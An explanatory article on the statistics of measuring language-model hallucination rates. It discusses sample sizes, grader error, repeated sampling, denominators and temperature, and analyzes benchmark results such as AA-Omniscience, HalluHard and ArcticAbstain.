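Zero errors in n samples do not show that a question's hallucination rate, p, is zero. The largest p that still has a 5% chance of producing no errors satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p close to 3/n because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation is too high for small n. The exact upper limit on p is 26% after ten abstentions in a row and 63% after three. A few repeats can show that answers vary, but they are weak evidence that a model always abstains.

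### What a rate of 0.1% requires

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 responses without a hallucination to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%. One hallucination among the 3,000 raises the upper limit on the rate to about 0.16%. A model whose true rate is exactly 0.1% has only a 5% chance of producing 3,000 responses without a hallucination. To have an 80% chance, a model would need a true rate below about 0.007%. A test of 1,000 responses is much too small, because a model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no hallucinations in 37% of such tests.

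Measuring a hallucination rate takes far more data than putting a limit on it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the approximation n ≈ p/ε², where n is the number of responses, p is the rate and ε is the desired standard error. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes 100,000 responses. The paper's own example, a failure rate of 0.001%, takes ten million for the same relative precision.

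These figures assume independent responses to questions drawn from the population of interest. Thirty runs of 100 questions also yield 3,000 responses, but if a model is always wrong on one question in 1,000, a set of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none of the bad ones, however often the developer repeats it. In general, with m runs of each question, the variance of the estimated rate is

Var(p_i)/Q + mean of p_i(1 − p_i) / (Qm)

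Extra runs shrink only the second term. For a fixed number of responses, asking each question once therefore gives the most precise average. Repeating questions means covering fewer of them, but it shows how the errors are distributed.

Errors can be concentrated in particular versions of a problem. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school math problems by changing names and numbers. On a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures at low reasoning effort occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. To save computation, Kim and colleagues test the failure-prone versions more often and give each failure there a correspondingly smaller weight. In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer responses than uniform sampling. It also distinguished between two models with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

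This does not show that most single-sample errors are systematic. The researchers counted a failure only when a majority vote over many samples was wrong, which removes most errors that occur in a minority of samples. They also excluded model-problem pairs with too few failures to analyze. Invented facts may have no counterpart to the fraction 2/7 for a tester to look for.

### Errors made by the grader

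At such low rates, mistakes in grading can outnumber hallucinations. If the true rate is h, the grader catches a share s of hallucinations and wrongly flags a share f of good responses, the measured rate is

hs + (1 − h)f

If a model hallucinates in 0.1% of its responses, and a grader catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the responses without hallucinations, the measured rate is about 1.09%, and more than nine in ten flagged responses contain no hallucination. The measured rate would be 1% even for a model that never hallucinated.

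If the developer knows s and f, the true rate is (measured rate − f)/(s − f). But a small error in f can greatly distort the result. If the developer believes f is 1% and it is really 1.1%, the corrected rate comes out at 0.2%, twice the true value. Measuring f with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about a million hand-checked good responses. Having people check every flagged response takes less work, since there are only about 1,100 out of 100,000 in this example. That removes false alarms if the checkers are right, but it does not find the hallucinations the grader missed.

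Automatic graders are often much less accurate than in this example. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes AI judges that the company tuned until they agreed with expert consensus 86% of the time, and reports at least one factual error in about 30% of responses. If the same agreement applied to factual errors, and every disagreement went in one direction, the true share could be as low as 16% or as high as 44%. With that much uncertainty, the judges could still show that errors are common, but they couldn't support a claim about a rate of 0.1%.

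Human graders disagree too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a computing education study in which 28 graders using the same rubric showed almost no agreement, and were inconsistent even when regrading work they had already marked. Checking a birthday is much easier than marking a program, so this study is closer to a worst case for grading hallucinations.

Grading errors can also look like either kind of hallucination. A wrong answer key marks the same correct response as false in every run, which looks like a rigid error. An AI grader that samples its verdicts may accept a response in one run and reject the identical response in the next, which looks like variation in the model being tested. Grading the same stored response several times reveals an inconsistent grader, but finding a wrong answer key requires checking the key itself.

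### Repeats combined with rewording

*Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark from Google, tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form families of four, each with one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

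The exam uses two measures of repeated performance. Pass@4 requires at least one correct answer in four attempts, and pass^4 requires all four to be correct. If a model has a chance r of being right on each attempt at a prompt, these are

pass@4 = 1 − (1 − r)^4 and pass^4 = r^4

At r = 97%, pass@4 is almost 100% and pass^4 is 89%. If the model is instead always right on 97% of prompts and always wrong on the rest, both measures are 97%. On the same set of prompts, the gap between the two measures is therefore the share of prompts that the model gets sometimes right and sometimes wrong across four runs.

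The main results apply the same idea to whole families, so a model must be right across variants as well as repeats. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and reached 100% on the family version of pass@4. On the family version of pass^4, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

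The family gap no longer measures only variation from sampling. A model that always counts the mugs correctly in three pictures and always miscounts them in the fourth adds to the gap, even though its answer to each picture never changes. Kelly and colleagues count both this pattern and answers that vary between runs as unreliable, which makes sense for a user who needs a correct answer. But the gap does not support the explanation in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) that small shifts in sampling turn right answers into wrong ones. Comparing pass@4 with pass^4 on individual prompts would test that explanation directly.

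The choice of questions also affects the results. An original question qualified only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. A question that a model always gets wrong is certain to qualify, while one that it gets wrong 5% of the time has a 19% chance of qualifying through that model. The exam therefore has a larger share of questions that models often get wrong than a random set of easy questions would. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so most of them are misread images, not invented facts. This makes the exam better evidence that single-run scores miss inconsistency than that models fail to abstain.

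### Repeats spread over weeks

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. For its first report on the results, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff annotated the repeated responses to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Staff assessed the responses for factuality, transparency, timeliness, civic responsibility and consistency.

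Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. Some models presented outdated information as current, or rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases the charity found clear failures of consistency, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks produces about 1,540 responses per model. These responses provide a lot of information about each of those questions but very little about any others. If a model answered one question correctly on all 70 days, the upper limit on its error rate for that question would be about 4%, assuming the chance of an error stayed constant.

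Over ten weeks, a chatbot's answers may change because the company has replaced the model, a search has returned different pages, or the facts themselves have changed. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and "when asked in different ways". A poor score means that users cannot rely on the chatbot's answers staying the same, but it does not show why they vary.

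An audit that asks new questions every day avoids the problem of a small fixed set. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes one in which researchers asked six chatbots 150 new questions a day, based on that day's BBC reporting, for two weeks in February 2026. Each chatbot faced 2,100 different questions. This design is suited to estimating average accuracy on news, but because it doesn't repeat questions, it cannot show whether a chatbot would have given the same wrong answer if asked again a minute later.

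### Repeats of the same prompt

The ArcticAbstain benchmark, from *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026), has 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, written from research papers. Each question has two versions. The first offers a correct answer, three false ones and the option "I abstain from answering". The second replaces the correct answer with another false one, so abstaining is the only right response. Eight models each answered both versions of every question three times in separate calls, giving 9,312 responses.

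When the correct answer was among the options, models abstained in 0% to 63% of responses. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by an average of only 5.05 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each. How often a model abstained therefore depended much more on its general caution than on whether the correct answer was present.

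Wilcox and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling whole questions 10,000 times, keeping all the responses to a question together. Each version produced 582 responses, from three calls on each of 194 questions, and treating those responses as independent would have made the estimates look more precise than they were.

The reported abstention rates pool the three calls without showing how often the calls disagreed, so they are as ambiguous as rates from a single run. ChatGPT Astra's rate of 63% could mean that it always abstained on 63% of the questions and never on the rest. It could also mean that it had a 63% chance of abstaining on every question, in which case about 70% of the questions would have drawn a mix of answers and abstentions over three calls. The individual responses would distinguish these cases.

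The benchmark also shows how much the denominator matters. The published metrics imply roughly these rates of false answers for two of the models:

| Denominator | ChatGPT Astra | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Responses when a correct option was available | 3% | 42% |
| All responses | 14% | 70% |
| Responses when no option was correct | 26% | 98% |
| Responses in which the model did not abstain | 46% | 71% |

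Every figure in a column describes the same set of responses, so someone could report ChatGPT Astra's rate of false answers as either 3% or 46% without an arithmetic error.

No Arctic specialist checked the questions, and the error rate of the answer key is unknown. If an option marked false is actually true, a model that picks it is marked wrong in all three calls. The paper also does not state the temperature, although Claude Fable 5.1, at least, accepts only the default.

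### Varying one thing at a time

To measure the effect of sampling, a tester has to send exactly the same prompt several times, in separate conversations, while keeping everything else fixed. Each of the other causes then needs its own comparison:

- **Rewording:** Ask every wording several times. If a model is wrong in five of ten runs with each of two wordings, sampling explains the variation. If it is wrong in all ten runs with one and none with the other, the wording does. With one run per wording, the two cases can look identical.
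- **Search results:** Save the pages that the model retrieved and supply the same pages in every run, or switch search off. If answers vary only with live search, the cause is the retrieved text or the model's choice of what to search for.
- **Model updates:** Use a dated version of the model where the company offers one, and complete the repeats within a short time. To compare two dates, run a batch on each.

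If a chatbot is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, collecting several responses on each day would help show whether anything had changed. If its chance of being right is 50% on both days, single responses from the two days will differ half the time. Now suppose ten responses on Sunday are all wrong and ten on Monday are all right. If nothing had changed, ten right answers out of 20 would all fall on the same day only about once in 92,000 cases. Something other than sampling almost certainly changed, though the counts do not show whether it was the model, the search results or the server's settings.

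Changing the temperature provides a further check, once the tester has confirmed that the endpoint applies the setting.

### What to report with a hallucination rate

A published rate is hard to interpret without five details:

- **Temperature.** Scale AI states that its leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge, uses a temperature of 0 "when configurable". Since several current models accept only the default of 1, such a ranking can compare greedy answers from one model with random draws from another.
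- **Truncation.** The report should give any cut-off, such as top-p, and say whether the software applies it before or after the temperature.
- **Runs per question.** The report should also give the number of distinct questions and say whether the score is an average over runs, a majority vote, or the share of questions with at least one error.
- **Whether the prompt invited abstention.** A request for a best guess almost eliminated GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA, so the exact wording is part of the result.
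- **The denominator.** The rate may be a share of all responses, of attempted answers, of unanswerable questions or of individual claims in a long text.

A complete statement might read: "On 1,000 questions with no knowable answer, each asked ten times at T = 1 with no cut-off and with permission to abstain, 2% of the 10,000 responses contained a false answer. These came from 120 questions, and on 8 of them the model gave the same false answer every time." In this invented example, those 8 questions account for 80 of the 200 false answers, and the other 120 come from questions on which the model's response varied.

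## How much hallucination remains in current models

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, calculates a model's hallucination rate by dividing its false answers by the number of questions it failed to answer correctly. In late 2026, without web search, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and about 57% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Because the rate leaves out questions answered correctly, Fable's 57% corresponds to false answers on only about 12% of all questions. Fable also answers more questions correctly than any other model on the test.

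### Three ways to divide the same errors

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the current version of the test, which the company launched in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. Each model answers every question once, without tools. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

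incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The test also has a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

The share of a model's responses that are false is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions it fails to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest reasoning effort, on the first version of the test. The model failed to answer 32.8% of the questions correctly, so 23.8% of all its responses were false (72.6% of 32.8%).

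These figures also give a net score of about 43 (67.2 − 23.8), which matches the model's score on the September leaderboard. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and abstained on 6.6%, so the remaining 2.4% must have been partial answers.

A rate with this denominator can rise even if a model gives no more false answers than before. The earlier Claude Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so 22.0% of its responses were false. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the hallucination rate rose by 9 points, while the share of false responses rose by less than 2 points. If that share had stayed at 22.0%, the rate would still have risen to 67%, because the newer model answered more questions correctly.

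The denominator matters just as much for GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, the two OpenAI models that differed on SimpleQA mainly in how often they abstained. The table gives the share of false answers under each denominator.

| False answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | o4-mini, SimpleQA | Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 21% | over 75% | 24% |
| Questions the model attempted | 57% | over 75% | 25% |
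| Questions not answered correctly | 25% | nearly 100% | 73% |

The answers GPT-5-mini gave were false 57% of the time, less often than o4-mini's. This suggests that it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, because if it had declined at random, its remaining answers would probably have been false about as often as o4-mini's.

### AA-Omniscience scores in late 2026

Artificial Analysis gives rates for several recent models, and the other columns are calculated with the formula above. "Max" and "medium" are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

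| Model | Version of the test | Correct | False, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1, November 2025 | 54% | 41% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 1, September 2026 | at most 60% | at least 36% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 1, September 2026 | at most 63% | at least 18% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1, late 2026 | 79% | 12% | about 57% |
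| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 1.1, late 2026 | at most 66% | about 1% to 4% | 4% |

The limits for the GPT models and Gemini 4 Carbon come from the leaderboards. For example, the three highest net scores on version 1.1 all belong to Claude Fable 5.2, and the lowest of these is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon scores at most 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, it cannot have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly. The 57% figure for Fable 5.2 could be anywhere from 51% to 63%, because the published accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 are rounded.

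Carbon gives fewer false answers than Fable 5.2 whichever denominator is used, but the real difference is much smaller than 4% versus 57% suggests. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If Carbon answers 50% of the questions correctly, 2% of its responses are false. In that case, with a penalty of 1 point per error, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Carbon scores 48. With a penalty of 9 points, Fable 5.2 scores −29 and Carbon scores 32.

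Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose 4 points. If Sol answered 56% correctly and Astra 60%, false answers fell from about 40% of all responses to about 20%. Other plausible accuracies also give a reduction of roughly half. Most of this reduction must come from more abstention, since correct answers rose by only 4 points.

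Rates this low would have been unusual a year earlier. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the lowest rate was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with a net score of 13, despite a hallucination rate of 88%. It led because it answered more questions correctly than its rivals, but it still attempted most of the questions it could not get right.

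Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. For version 1.1, the company removed questions that most models had come to answer correctly, along with 600 that it had made public, and it corrected or added others. Most models score lower on the new version as a result. But Fable 5.2 scores 67 on it, while Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the old one, so at least part of that gain is probably real. Memorized questions are also unlikely to explain much of the gain, because scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models.

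A model that abstains on every question has a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate does not show that a model knows much. The third-lowest rate on version 1.1 is 8%, for a small model, LFM3-1.7B. On Artificial Analysis's September leaderboard for the first version, the lowest rate was 1%, for the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B. Neither model ranks near the top for accuracy.

The Claude Fable figures include some answers from older Claude models, because Anthropic's software passes requests that it flags as a safety risk to an older model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 on its full set of benchmarks, this happened in about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. For Fable 5.1, older models produced about 4% of the output.

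The temperature used for these scores is less certain. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets it at 0 for models that do not reason before answering and 0.6 for those that do, unless the developer recommends another value, but it does not list the setting used for each model. Claude Fable 5.1 accepts only the default temperature of 1, and Google recommended 1 for Gemini 3, so the leading models may well have answered at T = 1.

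### Long answers with citations

Hallucination rates are much higher in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test that asks for detailed answers over three turns of conversation. It uses 950 opening questions, written or collected for the test: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the questions about research papers concern papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Another language model asks a follow-up question after each of the first two responses. The prompts tell the model being tested to support its factual claims with citations in the text.

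For the legal, research and medical questions, the grading works as follows:

1. A language model extracts individual claims, each with the source cited for it. It skips expressions of uncertainty.
2. The software searches the web for the source and retrieves its full text, including PDF files.
3. A judge model checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim.
4. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

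Checking a citation for hallucination requires the paper's full text, because a model can cite a real paper and misstate its contents. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but according to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time.

This definition covers more than false statements about the world. Under the instructions for legal claims, a citation is wrong if any detail in it is wrong, such as the year or the page, so a correct statement of the law with the wrong page number counts as a hallucination. A partly supported claim counts as unsupported. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

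Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge looks for packages, functions or installation commands that do not exist. A single invented function makes the whole response count as hallucinated. The headline rate averages the four subjects, although programming is measured as a share of responses and the other three as shares of claims. The results below are from February 2026.

| Model | Temperature | Without search | With search |
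|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | default | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 61.9% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0 | 76.8% | not tested |
| GLM-4.7 | 0 | 77.1% | not tested |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 0 | 80.1% | not tested |

The last three are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and they did clearly worse than the best commercial ones. Reasoning helped some models much more than others. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on the legal questions was 46.4% without reasoning and between 25.7% and 33.5% with different amounts of it. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting, and DeepSeek's average was about the same with or without reasoning.

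In every subject except programming, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, partly because the model's earlier mistakes remain in its context. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response to a research question appeared again in later ones. One bad draw in the first turn can therefore produce several errors. In programming, rates fell with each turn, perhaps because the conversations moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a particular function.

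### Why the rates differ so much

The GPT-5 family's measured hallucination rate varies widely between tests. Fan and colleagues note that it can be as low as about 1% without search on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers on well-documented topics. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, so at most 4.9% of its responses are false. On *HalluHard*, the same model without search had a hallucination rate of 64.8%.

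Some of this range comes from the choice of questions. In 2025, OpenAI published hallucination rates for seven of its models on three sets of long-answer questions, with browsing switched off. The rates ran from 0.8% to 37.7%, depending on the model and the set. Rates also vary by programming language. GPT-5 without reasoning invented something in 28.7% of its responses about Python and 62.0% of those about Elixir, a much less widely used language.

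Researchers also select questions for difficulty. *HalluWorld* (2026), which compares a model's statements with a reference model of an artificial world, has a hard subset of 12 test conditions in which at least five models hallucinated 20% of the time or more. GPT-5.5 averaged 17.1% on this subset and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 19.5%. GPT-5.5's rate was zero in two of the conditions and 37.5% in another. Such averages are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how often users encounter hallucinations.

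Longer answers tend to raise the measured hallucination rate when a test counts whole responses, as *HalluHard* does for programming. If a model hallucinated in 12% of its claims and the errors were independent, 47% of its five-claim responses would contain at least one hallucination.

Search lowers the hallucination rate considerably, but the size of the drop depends on whether the model reads the sources it finds. On research questions, the share of claims for which Opus 4.5 cited a missing or wrong source fell from 38.6% to 7.0% when it could search. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. The models could not open PDF files directly from the links they found, so they sometimes cited papers they had not read. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often,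 which may explain some of the difference.

In two cases, search did not lower the hallucination rate. Opus 4.5's rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on programming questions, and GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6% on legal questions. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

How often models abstain depends on the model and on the format of the task. AA-Omniscience does not penalize a model for declining a short question. *HalluHard* requires a full answer with citations, so a model has to avoid errors by leaving out details while still writing something useful. To test the effect of format, Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions, some about invented things and some about real but obscure ones. The models abstained much more often on these than in the long answers.

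The models abstained more often on invented paintings and papers than on obscure real ones, and gave more false answers about the real ones. This agrees with the evidence from models' internals that recognizing a name can be enough to prompt an answer. Reasoning increased abstention in GPT-5.2 but reduced it in DeepSeek's model.

### What share of these errors could be stray draws

None of these rates measures how many false answers came from sampling at T = 1. Measuring that would require running each question repeatedly, and Artificial Analysis runs each AA-Omniscience question only once per model.

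The published figures do, however, limit one kind of stray draw, in which a model usually abstains on a question but occasionally answers it falsely. As with GPT-5 and Grok 4 on SimpleQA, false answers of this kind cannot exceed the model's total abstentions. With a hallucination rate of h, abstentions make up at most a share 1 − h of the questions it did not answer correctly, so the share of its false answers that can be of this kind is at most

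(1 − h) / h

| Model | Hallucination rate | Largest share of false answers from questions it usually declines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | about 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4% | 100% |

At most 28% of Fable 5.1's false answers were on questions it usually declined, because it abstained on only 6.6% of the questions and gave false answers to 23.8%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was at most 9%, so better abstention training would have reduced its false answers far more than a lower temperature would have.

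That limit does not apply to Gemini 4 Carbon. Its errors could all be stray draws spread across the questions it cannot answer, or they could all be rigid errors on about 4% of those questions. The sampling explanation is therefore least plausible for models that rarely abstain, but it remains possible for those with the lowest hallucination rates.

The table leaves out another kind of stray draw, in which a model usually answers a question correctly but occasionally gets it wrong. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so some of its 12% of false responses could be of this kind. A lower temperature would reduce those errors as well.

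Fan and colleagues varied the temperature on *HalluHard*. Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% at T = 0 and 59.6% at T = 1. GLM-4.7 had rates of 77.1% at T = 0, 77.2% at T = 0.6 and 77.5% at T = 1. Lowering the temperature therefore had no noticeable effect on how often either model hallucinated in long answers with citations. Within individual subjects, the rate changed by up to 5 percentage points, but not in a consistent direction. For example, GLM-4.7's rate on legal questions was lowest at T = 0.6.

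Opus 4.5 made unsupported claims on *HalluHard* at the same rate at T = 0, where the software always chooses the most likely token, as at T = 1. This is good evidence that random draws are not the main reason for the high rates on that benchmark, though the result may not carry over to short questions, where models abstain much more. The content of each error could still depend on sampling, because a model may invent a different citation each time someone asks at T = 1 and settle on one of them at T = 0 without changing the rate.
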